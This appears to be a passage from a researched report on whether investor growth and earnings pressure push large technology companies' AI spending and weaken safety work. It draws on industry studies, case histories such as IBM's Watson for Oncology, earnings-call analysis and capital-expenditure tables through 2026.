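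Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators hurry to approve drugs, rather than to reject them, because everyone can count approvals immediately, while harm may take years to appear. Product launches are also easy to count immediately, and their harm may also take years to appear. An AI company that releases a model just before a conference or the end of the year may be responding to a deadline its own staff set, and a privately owned company could easily do the same.

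### Release dates in the film industry

Film studios that were listed or had listed parents were more likely than private studios to release their most promising films, judged by production cost or the director's record, in the last month of a quarter. They were more likely to do this when their films from the quarter's first month had done badly. The comparison covers 3,094 American films released between 1997 and 2019, of which listed studios released 2,347 and private studios 747.

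Changes to release dates show a similar pattern. When studios had first scheduled an expensive film for the last month of a quarter, listed studios released it in the last month of a quarter 72% of the time and private studios 62%. For cheaper films, the figures were 71% for listed studios and 85% for private ones. Expensive films from listed studios came out 65 days late on average, and those from private studios 235 days late.

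It is doubtful how much of this is rushing. Private studios such as IFC Films and Magnolia Pictures differ from Disney in many ways besides ownership, and cinema chains strongly influence when films open. Releasing a film late in a quarter is also a poor way to raise that quarter's revenue. *Transformers: Age of Extinction* opened five days before the end of a quarter in June 2014 and took only 45% of its US box office by then. Films that listed studios released in the last month of a quarter earned less abroad, perhaps because the studios had less time to organise international releases, but their US revenue and overall return were not significantly lower.

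### The cost of announcing a delay

A company has a stronger reason to hurry once it has promised a launch date. *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* covers 101 companies that announced they would miss a promised date. After adjusting for normal share price movements, their market value fell by an average of 5.25%, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars.

Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal, professors of operations management, later examined more than 450 listed companies that had delayed products between 1987 and 2003. Georgia Tech's *Profits Crash When Firms Delay Product Launches* reports that announcing a delay cut shareholder value by about 12% on average, and that the companies' profitability also declined. Hendricks and Singhal therefore considered the share price falls rational. They thought software, hardware and drug companies were especially vulnerable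 because customers await their products more eagerly and may buy from a rival instead.

A delay often reveals that a product is in trouble, and investors would lower their valuation for that reason alone, so these losses don't measure the cost of careful testing. Neither sample includes companies that shipped a faulty product on time, so the samples can't show whether shipping on schedule would have cost less. The dollar losses also suggest that many companies in the earlier sample were small. One late product matters far less to Alphabet or Microsoft, unless investors take it as a sign that the company is falling behind in AI generally.

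Still, of the evidence from other industries, this comes closest to growth pressure. A delay removes growth that investors had already priced in, and the shares fall immediately. Managers can avoid this drop by not announcing a date until the product is ready, but then they give up any rise in the share price that an earlier announcement would have brought.

### Innovation under pressure

Many managers admit they would sacrifice future projects for current profit. *Going Public*, by Wies and Moorman, cites a 2005 survey in which 80% of managers were willing to cut research and development to meet a profit target, and 55% would delay a project they expected to add value.

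Wies and Moorman studied how going public affects innovation by comparing 40,000 product launches between 1980 and 2011 by makers of packaged consumer goods, some of which went public while others stayed private. After listing, companies launched about 12% more new products and more versions of each, such as extra flavours or package sizes. But they produced fewer breakthroughs and were less likely to enter categories new to them. Companies that left the stock market launched fewer products and entered more new categories, though they produced no more breakthroughs than before.

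This resembles the complaint that technology companies add small AI features to all their products. But going public also brings in cash, which is how Wies and Moorman explain the extra launches. They also found that breakthroughs fell less in industries with fast-growing sales, so the drop may not apply to AI.

Investor pressure can even delay product launches. Moorman and co-authors report in *Firm Innovation and the Ratchet Effect Among Consumer Packaged Goods Firms* that listed companies sometimes hold products back so that the number of launches keeps rising. Investors reward this, but it hurts sales.

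Some of the best-designed research finds benefits from pressure. *Innovation Under Pressure* (Almeida, Fos and colleagues, 2024) studies companies that could meet an earnings-per-share forecast by buying back shares. A company that earns $100 million and has 100 million shares earns $1.00 a share, and buying back 1% of them raises this to $1.01 with no extra profit. The paper compares companies that would have narrowly missed their forecast without a buyback to companies that would have narrowly met it anyway. Chance largely decides which group a company falls into, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

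Over the following year, the companies with a reason to buy back shares spent less on R&D but obtained more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. The gains came from companies that were already good at turning research into patents, and on average those companies did not cut R&D. Less productive companies made the cuts. This supports Jensen's view that managers with surplus cash waste some of it. It provides little evidence about safety, because a company can improve its patents while neglecting to test its products.

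Companies may also make cuts that look short-sighted to show strength. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (2026) uses a 2003 mutual fund scandal that put pressure on the prices of shares held by the funds involved. Companies with more of these funds as shareholders were more likely to cut R&D to reach forecasts, and this behaviour went with better long-run performance. However, an earlier study in Wies and Moorman's review found that company value fell over the five years after such cuts. Economists have not settled whether earnings pressure harms innovation overall.

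### Applying these results to AI

Earnings pressure cannot explain the rise in AI spending, because a company that only wanted to meet this quarter's forecast would buy fewer chips. Caskey and Ozel's 12% figure may not apply to large technology companies, because Chen and colleagues found that the link between profit targets and recalls was weaker at companies with more growth opportunities. Investors may forgive these companies a missed forecast as long as sales are growing, or the companies may have more to lose from a damaged reputation.

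The two pressures can combine, however, because companies account for salaries and chips differently. Suppose a company expects to miss its quarterly profit forecast by $100 million. It could close the gap by cutting $100 million from that quarter's salaries and other running costs. If it writes off chips evenly over five years, each dollar it spends on them lowers a quarter's profit by only five cents, so it would have to cancel $2 billion of chips to save the same amount. A safety team's cost is largely salaries. Growth pressure can therefore lead a company to buy chips that lower its profits for years, while earnings pressure leads it to look for savings among its staff.

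The conditions that protected workers are also weaker for people who use AI. Employers eventually pay for many injuries through insurance, higher wages or lost contracts, yet Caskey and Ozel still found that managers overlooked them. Someone harmed by a chatbot has no union and may struggle to prove what caused the harm.

If earnings pressure weakens AI safety work, cuts to safety teams should be most common when a company's profit is close to its forecast. Growth pressure should instead lead to early launches even when profit is well above forecast, especially after a rival's product has made investors doubt the company's future.

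## What happened when earlier dominant companies chased new growth?

Dominant companies have often failed when they turned to a new technology for growth. Of seven well-known attempts since 1995, two clearly succeeded, both at Microsoft. The other five, Google's social network, IBM's medical AI, General Electric's industrial software, Amazon's voice assistant and Facebook's metaverse, have not become the large, profitable businesses their leaders hoped for. Growth pressure is easiest to see at IBM and General Electric, whose older businesses had stopped growing. In the other cases, fear of a rival or a founder's conviction explains the attempt at least as well as growth pressure does.

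### Microsoft's turn to the internet

Microsoft did not need the internet to keep growing in 1995. Its revenue rose 28% in the year to June 1995 and 46% the year after, helped by the release of Windows 95, according to Microsoft's *Management's Discussion and Analysis* for 1996. The company warned shareholders that the market for desktop applications had become saturated, but its executives were more worried about Netscape. They feared that its Navigator browser might let programmers write software that ran on any operating system, so customers would no longer need Windows.

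In May 1995, Bill Gates assigned the internet "the highest level of importance" in *The Internet Tidal Wave*, a memo to his executives (Gates, 1995). Emails from the later antitrust trial, summarised by the programmer Luu, include a suggestion that Microsoft might "head them off" if it acted immediately. Gates presented the new strategy to journalists and analysts in December 1995 (Microsoft, 1995). A year later, Microsoft (1997) told shareholders that it had delivered on its commitment to "embrace and extend the Internet".

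The judge's findings of fact (US Department of Justice, 2006) describe how Microsoft pushed its own browser, Internet Explorer. In early 1995, the company planned to sell it as part of an add-on to Windows. Instead, it gave the browser away with every copy of Windows and barred computer makers from removing it. In January 1997, executives agreed to delay Windows 98 until a new version of the browser was ready, although this meant that computer makers would miss the Christmas season.

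According to findings on the US Department of Justice's website, Internet Explorer's share of browser use rose from about 5% to between 45% and 50% by late 1998, while Navigator's fell from about 80% to the mid-50s. Bundling was one reason, but Microsoft also spent more than $100 million a year on development, and by late 1997 about as many reviewers preferred its browser as preferred Navigator. Still, Microsoft's research found that people tended to use whichever browser was easiest to reach and rarely switched. Internet Explorer's market share is therefore weak evidence of how many people would have chosen it.

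### Google+ and staff bonuses

Google's revenue grew 24% in 2010, but Facebook was taking its users' attention and its engineers. In his first week as chief executive in April 2011, co-founder Larry Page tied employees' bonuses to the company's success in social products. Bonuses could be up to 25% larger if the strategy worked and up to 25% smaller if it did not, according to a leaked memo quoted in CIO's *Google CEO Page hones in on social networking* (2011). Time's *The Facebook Fulcrum* reports that the rule applied to everyone. Fortune (2011) called the policy "probably the clumsiest move so far", but noted that it gave more than 20,000 people a reason to think about social networking.

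Google launched its social network, Google+, that June and connected it to its other products. From 2013, people needed a Google+ account to comment on YouTube. This produced many accounts but little use. When Google announced in October 2018 that it would close the consumer version, it said that 90% of visits lasted less than five seconds. It also disclosed a software fault that could have exposed data from up to 500,000 accounts. Google had found and fixed the fault seven months earlier without telling users.

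Unlike a browser, which works equally well whatever other people use, a social network is useful only if a person's friends use it too. Google could sign people up through its existing products, but it could not get their friends to move from Facebook.

### General Electric's software targets

General Electric (GE) had little growth in its main businesses when its chief executive, Jeffrey Immelt, set out to turn it into a "top 10 software company" by 2020. Its software, called Predix, collected data from machines such as turbines and elevators to predict when they would fail. According to AJOT's *GE Sees $15 Billion in Software Sales in Digital Transformation*, Immelt told shareholders that software sales were $5 billion and growing 20% a year, and he wanted each industrial unit to build at least $1 billion in digital sales. The 2020 target of $15 billion required growth of about 25% a year.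 GE told investors that the market would be worth $225 billion by then.

Fortune (2016) noted that GE had promoted its Predix software for years, but customers could not buy it in its then-current form until February 2016, and GE did not report Predix revenue separately. In The New York Times' *G.E., the 124-Year-Old Software Start-Up* (2016), the software entrepreneur Thomas Siebel said of GE's staff, "they're not software people". Siebel ran a competing company, but GE's later troubles supported his criticism.

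By August 2017 GE had spent more than $4 billion on its digital strategy, according to Fox Business' *GE shifts strategy, financial targets for digital business after missteps*. It had planned to build its own data centres but gave up because Amazon and Microsoft had already spent tens of billions of dollars on theirs. GE's code had bugs, and some applications lacked features customers wanted. In spring 2017 GE stopped for two months to fix the problems. It also cut its 2020 target to $12 billion by no longer counting $3 billion of hardware.

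Customers wanted some of this software, and orders rose 24% in the first half of 2017. But disappointing revenue contributed to a 25% fall in GE's shares that year. In December 2018, GE announced plans to move its industrial software into a separate business with $1.2 billion in annual software revenue. That was a tenth of the revised target, though the two figures cover different products.

### Watson's cancer advice

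IBM was under even more pressure to find growth. By September 2017 its revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row. IBM was counting partly on Watson, the AI system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and described health care as a $200 billion market.

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for cancer patients, and hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient for Watson's products. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news site STAT, concluded that IBM had released it in a "rush to bolster flagging revenue" without fully assessing the difficulties of using it in hospitals around the world. The reporters inferred this from dozens of interviews, not from an IBM document. IBM had run no clinical trials, and no independent study had tested whether the product worked. Most published research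 measured how often Watson agreed with doctors. Agreement reached 96% for some cancers in some countries, but was only about 33% at a Danish hospital, which decided not to buy it.

Stronger evidence came from two internal presentations that Andrew Norden, deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, gave in June and July 2017. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes them. Customers and IBM's own specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one case, Watson recommended chemotherapy with the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage.

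Norden largely blamed the training. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, had invented patients and entered the treatments they would choose. Only one or two doctors trained the system for each type of cancer, using between 106 and 635 cases for each of the eight cancers he listed. He also wrote that IBM had designed its studies in a way that made bad results unlikely, and that a rigorous study would now be "a very high-risk endeavor" because the product was already on sale. In the STAT investigation that September, he dismissed the idea that IBM should have run a trial first, comparing Watson to parachutes.

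Managers in the Watson Health division therefore knew of the problems by mid-2017 at the latest. That June, the division's general manager, Deborah DiSanzo, nevertheless told STAT that doctors would revolt if she took the product away. In April 2018, senior vice president John Kelly said it was going "fabulously". IBM replied to STAT that it had released 11 updates in the previous year. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bleeding patient was part of a system test, not a real person. Norden's documents do not mention harm to any patient.

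Oncologists could usually overrule Watson's bad advice, but some hospitals had no oncologists. One such hospital, in Mongolia's capital, followed Watson's suggestions almost every time. Patients there may still have received better advice than they would have without Watson, but nobody at the hospital could easily recognise a mistake.

Of the seven cases, this one comes closest to showing that growth pressure weakened safety work. A company with falling revenue kept selling a medical product after its own staff had called some of the product's advice unsafe. A senior manager saw a proper test as a commercial risk. However, the share price does not appear in the documents, and a private company with disappointing sales might have done the same.

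According to Verdict, IBM spent more than $4 billion on acquisitions to build Watson Health, including $2.6 billion on the data company Truven (DOTmed's *IBM has sold the data and analytics business of Watson Health*). In 2022 it sold much of the division for "more than $1 billion" (ITPro's *IBM to sell off Watson Health assets*). The difference is only a rough guide to IBM's loss, because the company kept some of the business and had earned revenue from the rest.

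### Alexa and the metaverse

Amazon sold its Echo speakers cheaply, hoping people would use Alexa, the built-in voice assistant, to shop. Most used it to set alarms or check the weather. One former employee worried that Amazon had hired 10,000 people to build "a smart timer", according to Mobile World Live.

The Wall Street Journal found that Amazon's devices division, which makes the Echo and other products, lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. According to GeekWire's summary of that report, managers justified the losses by crediting each device with a "downstream impact" based on what its owners went on to spend with Amazon. This is reasonable if the device caused the spending. But if someone who already spent $500 a year at Amazon buys an Echo and then spends $520, only $20 of that could be due to the Echo. Amazon replied that it judges its businesses in several ways and that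 the division had created many profitable ones.

In late 2022, Amazon planned to lay off roughly 10,000 people, with the largest share of cuts in its devices division (Fortune, 2022). Yet Amazon and its partners have sold around 500 million Alexa devices (Fortune, 2024). Amazon did not report the division's results separately, so it is very unlikely to have taken the division's losses to impress investors.

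Facebook made its losses much more visible. In October 2021, when it renamed itself Meta, it told investors that Reality Labs, its virtual and augmented reality division, would reduce that year's operating profit by about $10 billion. Its total revenue grew 37% in 2021, so the core business was not stalling yet. Meta's shares then fell by almost two-thirds during 2022, but Reality Labs' yearly loss rose to $13.7 billion in 2022 and $16.1 billion in 2023. Zuckerberg's conviction and voting control explain the continued spending better than a desire to please investors does, because a company catering to investors would have cut it.

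Meta's Reality Labs division lost close to $88 billion between late 2020 and mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026). It lost another $4.13 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $443 million, according to 杨's *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (2026), published on the Chinese news site DoNews. That brings the total to about $92 billion.

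In January 2026 Meta cut about 1,500 jobs at Reality Labs and shifted money from virtual reality to AI glasses and other wearables. It expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. The $3 billion to $4 billion reduction in losses is at most 3% of the $135 billion to $145 billion in capital expenditure that Meta plans for 2026, so it can pay for only a small part of the company's AI plans.

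In Morningstar's *Meta Earnings*, an analyst called Reality Labs, Meta's metaverse division, a "scarring" misallocation of capital and said it had led investors to doubt the company's AI spending too.

### Microsoft's move into cloud computing

Microsoft was a more typical mature incumbent when it launched its cloud service, Azure, in 2010. Its revenue had fallen 3% in the year to June 2009, its first annual decline since going public. In April 2015 it told investors that its commercial cloud business would reach sales of $20 billion a year by mid-2018, and it reached that level in October 2017. Azure alone brought in more than $75 billion in the year to June 2025.

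Microsoft also bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 and wrote off $7.6 billion the following year. The same company, with the same shareholders, had both a great success and an expensive failure in these years, so growth pressure alone cannot explain why some pivots succeed.

### What separated the successes from the failures

The growth figures below come from each company's accounts for the year its pivot began or the year before, except that GE's and IBM's entries cover the whole period.

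| Pivot | Company's revenue growth | Known cost | How the company pushed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, internet (1995) | 28% | Over $100 million a year on the browser | Free with Windows; computer makers could not remove it | Nearly half of browser use by late 1998, and an antitrust case |
| Microsoft, cloud (2010) | −3% | Tens of billions of dollars on data centres | Moved Office customers to online subscriptions | Reached its sales target early |
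| Google+ (2011) | 24% | Not published | Staff bonuses; links to YouTube and other products | Closed to consumers in 2019 |
| GE, Predix (from about 2011) | Roughly flat | Over $4 billion by 2017 | Sales targets for each industrial unit | Far below its sales target |
| Amazon, Alexa (2014) | 20% | Over $25 billion lost on all devices, 2017–2021 | Cheap speakers | About 500 million devices, used mostly for simple tasks |
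| IBM, Watson Health (2015) | Falling | Over $4 billion on acquisitions | Heavy advertising | Much of it sold for over $1 billion |
| Facebook, metaverse (2021) | 37% | About $92 billion in operating losses | Renamed the whole company | Small sales; money moved to wearables |

Amazon and Meta counted their losses against profit each year, so neither had to announce a single large write-off when its plans changed.

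Demand that another company had already demonstrated may explain the successes better than how hard a company pushed its product, since almost every company pushed hard. Netscape was charging for its browser before Microsoft gave one away, and Amazon was renting out servers before Azure existed. But nobody had shown that people wanted to shop by voice or work in virtual reality. Google+ is an exception, since Facebook had proved that people wanted social networks, but Facebook's users had much more to lose by switching.

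Microsoft also stayed closer to what it already knew, because browsers and cloud services are software for people and companies that already used Windows. GE had to learn to sell software, and IBM had to learn medicine from a few doctors at one hospital.

The failures also lasted longer because managers relied on flattering measures. Amazon credited Alexa with shopping that might have happened anyway, GE counted hardware as digital revenue, and IBM tested whether Watson agreed with doctors instead of whether patients did better. Microsoft's cloud figure was flattering too, since it included Office subscriptions that partly replaced older sales, but a flattering measure does less damage when customers are paying for the product.

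These seven cases cannot show how often growth pressure leads to bad investments, because they are all famous attempts and companies abandon many others before outsiders hear of them. With so few cases and so many differences between them, the successes could easily share a feature by chance. The table also doesn't measure growth pressure directly, since investors may expect even faster growth from a company already growing at 30%.

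Good decisions can also produce a high failure rate. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on each of five projects, loses everything on four and ends up with a business worth $100 billion from the fifth. It has doubled its money, even though a critic could accurately say that four of its five projects failed. This defence holds only if the company stops failing projects before their losses wipe out the gains, and it applies only to shareholders' returns, not to harm to customers or patients.

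## What do executives tell investors about AI, and do their actions match?

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have told investors that they will spend heavily on AI, and they have done so. Their statements are less reliable on why they are spending, and they reveal little about safety. Most of the evidence comes from earnings calls, which listed companies hold each quarter after publishing their results. Executives read prepared remarks, then take questions from analysts, many of whom publish the profit forecasts discussed earlier. Transcripts are public, so researchers can compare thousands of calls.

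### Turning calls into data

The simplest method is to search call transcripts for a keyword such as "AI". This treats a company that sells AI chips the same as one that uses a chatbot in its call centre, and it includes calls on which only an analyst raised the subject. Keyword searches also overcount. *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement* (2026), a study of public filings, checked 305 AI-investment labels produced by a keyword method and kept only 151.

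Topic models group words that tend to occur together. A model might put "chips", "capacity" and "power" in one topic, which could help a researcher find discussions of AI data centres even when nobody says "AI". But the researcher has to choose the number of topics and decide what each one means, and an electricity company might use the same words about something else.

Newer studies use a language model to read each passage. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) used a small open model because there were too many passages to classify by hand. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) used a three-step process on calls from about 15,000 companies, and counted a company as adopting a technology if any checked passage on the call indicated it. The checking step matters because this kind of rule magnifies small errors. If a model wrongly flags 1% of passages, a call with 50 passages has about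 a 40% chance of at least one false flag. The study's results were consistent with job postings when compared by industry. It concluded that the labels probably rank companies correctly even if the overall level is too high or too low.

### How many companies mention AI

In the quarter when ChatGPT came out, 78 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, mentioned AI on their earnings calls, according to the data company FactSet (2023). Its analyst John Butters reported 177 two quarters later in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Companies Citing "AI" on Q2 Earnings Calls* (2023). After a brief dip, the number kept rising, and FactSet counted 210 for the first quarter of 2025. A year later it was 337, or 68% of calls, the most in at least ten years, according to *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing "AI"* (Butters, 2026). That was only three more than the previous quarter,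 so the count may be levelling off. It has little room to rise among technology companies, 97% of which mentioned AI, or financial companies, 92% of which did.

Companies differ widely in how often they mention AI on earnings calls. In early 2024, the average S&P 500 call contained 11 mentions, but the median was only 5, and Meta's call had 95, according to FactSet figures republished by EasyEquities (2024). Large technology companies were already mentioning AI often in 2023. A Reuters count carried by ThePrint found 62 mentions on Alphabet's call that July and 58 on Microsoft's, up from 52 and 35 three months before.

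### The reasons executives give

Alphabet's main argument in 2024 was that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Pichai said this on the *2024 Q2 Earnings Call*, when Ross Sandler of Barclays asked whether the industry might have too much AI capacity by the following year and what return Alphabet expected. Pichai added that the equipment had a long useful life, so Alphabet could use it elsewhere in the business if it did build too much. He gave no figure for the return.

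This reasoning can be sound. Suppose a company would lose $20 billion if it didn't build a data centre and the demand arrived. If it built one and the demand didn't arrive, it would lose $4 billion after finding other uses for the equipment. With these invented numbers, building is worthwhile if the chance of demand is above one in six.

But growth pressure can distort this calculation. Suppose half of the $20 billion is a fall in the share price that managers fear if the company looks slow. Without that fear, the chance of demand would have to be above 29% to justify building. The argument also weakens as spending rises, because a company presumably builds first for the customers it is surest of. Alphabet's finance chief, Ruth Porat, said on the same call that servers were the largest part of its capital spending, ahead of data centres. Servers become obsolete much sooner than buildings.

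In a September 2025 podcast interview, Zuckerberg said more bluntly that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk.

Both men described a fear of falling behind, which fits the race explanation and the fear of losing the core business. Their statements don't rule out growth pressure, because executives are unlikely to tell investors that a project exists to please them.

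By 2026 executives were talking more about orders and revenue. Business Chief's *Big Tech Earnings* (2026) reports that Alphabet's cloud backlog nearly doubled in the first quarter, to $460 billion, and that Microsoft's AI business had reached an annual revenue rate of $37 billion, up 123%. Jassy said Amazon's cloud business was growing at its fastest rate in 15 quarters. By October, Google Cloud's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $30.7 billion and its operating profit had tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Pichai's bet looks better than it did in 2024, at least in cloud computing.

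Executives still talk about growth. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote on LinkedIn that AI would bring "TAM expansion", meaning a larger market for the company to sell to. In Aghion and Stein's terms, he was telling investors that q had gone up, so pursuing growth was the right strategy again.

### Telling information from promotion

Investors learn something from a claim when making it falsely would be risky. Alphabet, for example, would face lawsuits and regulatory action if it invented a backlog. Zuckerberg took no such risk when he said in early 2026 that Meta was "on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people", because the claim has no date and no agreed meaning. MarketWatch's *Corporate America hunts for 'generational' growth in AI* (2026) found that executives called AI a "generational" shift that autumn, but they also used the word for trading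 cards and flights to Fort Lauderdale.

Microsoft's $37 billion in AI revenue is real, but Microsoft decides which products count as part of its AI business, just as GE for a while counted hardware as digital revenue.

Accurate figures can also mislead if executives choose the flattering ones. In October 2026 Pichai said AI investment had made the number of Google searches grow at its fastest yearly rate in five years. But Search revenue grew by only 12% that quarter, down from the 17% he reported for the previous quarter in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). Perhaps the additional searches earn less, or advertisers were spending less for unrelated reasons. Investors were evidently not reassured, since Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading, according to *Alphabet stock drops after profit and sales fall* (Love and Alba, 2026).

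Executives' answers to analysts sometimes include information that outsiders would not otherwise have. In July 2026 Alphabet's managers explained how they divide up scarce computing power, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript with a summary in Chinese. Developing the most advanced models, with the aim of artificial general intelligence, comes first, followed by Search, YouTube and the main cloud products. To serve large cloud customers in the meantime, Alphabet uses outside capacity from companies such as SpaceX, at a high short-term cost.

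This is some evidence that present demand alone doesn't drive the spending, because a company that only wanted to fill orders would give its chips to paying customers first. It fits better with a technological race or a conviction about AI. But the explanations overlap, since cloud customers are paying partly for access to better models.

Porat also told investors in 2024 that Alphabet was slowing the growth of its expenses to make room for higher depreciation, the yearly charge for writing off equipment. Its headcount had fallen again that quarter, although it was still hiring engineers for its cloud business and infrastructure. This fits the combination of growth pressure and earnings pressure described earlier. Nothing she said indicates that Alphabet cut safety staff.

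### Whether AI talk predicts anything

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) found that the sensitivity of a company's share price to AI's fortunes on the stock market did not clearly predict how often its managers mentioned deploying AI. The study measured that sensitivity first, then counted managers' sentences about AI on calls over the next six months. Once it separated out sensitivity to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), companies whose shares were more sensitive to AI in general mentioned deploying it less often. If managers talked about AI simply to please investors, those companies should have mentioned it more. This partial test therefore counts against a simple form of catering to investors, though it covers talk at companies in general rather than spending at the largest ones.

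Mentioning AI is also a poor guide to a company's share price. Shares of companies that mentioned it on their calls for the first quarter of 2026 had risen by an average of 13.1% since the start of the year, compared with 7.7% for the others, according to Butters. But the median gain was lower for companies that mentioned AI (5.5%) than for the others (6.2%), so a few big gains explain the higher average. For the previous quarter's calls, companies that mentioned AI had the lower average gain, 1.5% against 5.6% between the end of December and 10 March (FactSet, 2026).

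Few companies put numbers on what AI does for them. State of AI's *Fortune 500 Earnings Calls* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs tally in which 10% of the companies discussing AI measured its effect on particular uses and 1% measured its effect on earnings. Where companies did measure, the typical productivity gain was about 30% in customer support and software development. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Not Boosting Corporate Earnings* (2026) reports that Goldman found in August that the jump in companies' AI spending had not yet brought a matching rise in their earnings. Companies have good reason to tell investors about real gains, so the lack of figures suggests that many gains were still small or hard to isolate. But benefits from a new technology often take years to show up in profits, and competition may force companies to pass them on to customers.

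### AI washing

"AI washing" means exaggerating how much a company uses or invests in AI. Researchers usually detect it by comparing what a company says with what it does, as measured by patents or capital spending. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) cites two studies of Chinese markets that estimate its prevalence at 12% to 15%, with higher rates in industries that receive state subsidies. The paper argues that generative AI has made the problem worse because any company can now easily produce a sophisticated account of its AI work, so investors can no longer treat one as a sign of competence.

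Exaggeration seems to help share prices at first. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), also about China, found that shares of companies with the largest gaps between talk and action did better than expected for three to six months after the disclosure. Industries with more AI washing later produced fewer high-quality patents. The study's explanation is that AI washing did harm by misdirecting money, but industries with few real inventions to describe may simply exaggerate more.

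Enforcement in the United States has mostly reached small companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, settled its first AI-washing cases in March 2024. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $40 million. They alleged that the founder told investors purchases were automated when people in call centres were completing them. Nate had no listed shares, which suggests that pressure to raise money can also tempt founders of young companies to exaggerate their use of AI.

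Among the five large companies, Apple has faced a similar accusation. In June 2025, shareholders sued, alleging that Apple had misled them about how soon an AI version of its voice assistant Siri would be ready. Apple had advertised that version in 2024 but later delayed it.

Research on AI washing is of little use for judging Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, because they really are spending money on AI. Researchers usually treat capital spending as proof that a company means what it says. A company that built unnecessary data centres to please investors would easily pass that test, even though it would be spending far more to please them than a company that only talked about AI.

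### Safety on earnings calls

The two Alphabet calls discussed above provide a small sample for counting how often analysts ask about safety. A question counts as a safety question if it is about whether AI systems might harm people, how the company tests them, or whether it has delayed a release because of a risk. Questions about privacy or the financial risk of overbuilding do not count.

| Alphabet call | Questions counted | Mainly about AI | About AI safety |
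|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024, first six analysts | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| July 2026, from StatementDog's summary | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The AI questions in 2024 were about adoption, advertising in AI search results, cloud sales, returns on spending, the pace of technical progress, and when AI would raise customers' revenue. One analyst asked about cookies and the Chrome browser, which touches on privacy. In 2026 the AI questions were about returns, chip supply, computing capacity, and competition between models.

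Pichai came closest to the subject in 2024, when he was asked how far Google had got with AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above search results. He said Google had "taken a conservative start, focused on quality", then said it would expand the feature to more countries and more searches. Porat's call for "responsible" behaviour in her farewell remarks was about investment.

Seventeen questions to one company are far too few to show how often safety comes up. Even if one question in ten were normally about safety, there would be about a one-in-six chance that none of the 17 were. The count also leaves out executives' prepared remarks and everything Alphabet publishes elsewhere about testing its models.

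Analysts probably rarely ask about safety because they are trying to forecast profit, and most harm to users never appears in a company's accounts. They also can't look up how often Alphabet has postponed an AI launch for safety reasons, as they could look up a factory's recorded injuries.

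## Does the stock market drive AI spending?

Rising share prices may have encouraged the AI spending boom, but falling ones had not ended it by December 2026. Alphabet's shares dropped sharply in July and again in October, after results that showed heavy spending, but the company kept announcing new data centres. If managers had been spending mainly to please investors, they would be expected to cut back, unless contracts prevented it or they had not had time.

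### Spending and cash flow since 2022

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $150 billion a year on capital expenditure in 2022 and 2023. They plan to spend almost five times as much in 2026. The table is in billions of dollars.

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) | 2027 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | About 300 |
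| Amazon | 58 | 48 | 78 | 128 | About 220 | – |
| Microsoft | 28 | 41 | 76 | 118 | About 170 | – |
| Meta | 32 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | – |
| All four | 150 | 150 | 245 | 410 | About 730 | About 950 |

The figures up to 2025 are rounded from the companies' accounts. Microsoft's accounting year ends in June, so its row is the sum of the quarters in each calendar year. Microsoft's and Meta's figures include leased equipment, while Amazon's are net of proceeds from sales and incentives.

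The 2027 figures are less certain. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said only that capex would "increase significantly" (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). The $300 billion figure comes from *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The combined figure is an average of analysts' estimates from July, reported in *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026).

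From 2023 to 2025 all four companies could pay for their capital spending from their own businesses, although Amazon had fallen short in 2022. Free cash flow, again in billions of dollars, was:

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 60 | 69 | 73 | 73 |
| Amazon | −12 | 37 | 38 | 11 |
| Microsoft | 60 | 67 | 70 | 77 |
| Meta | 18 | 43 | 52 | 44 |

Alphabet's capex rose 74% in 2025 without reducing its free cash flow, because its older businesses were producing more cash. But its free cash flow fell in 2026, to −$5.9 billion in the second quarter and −$9.1 billion in the third. Meta's fell to $784 million and then to −$2.1 billion. Amazon's trailing 12-month free cash flow fell from $11.2 billion in December 2025 to $1.2 billion in March and −$42.4 billion in September.

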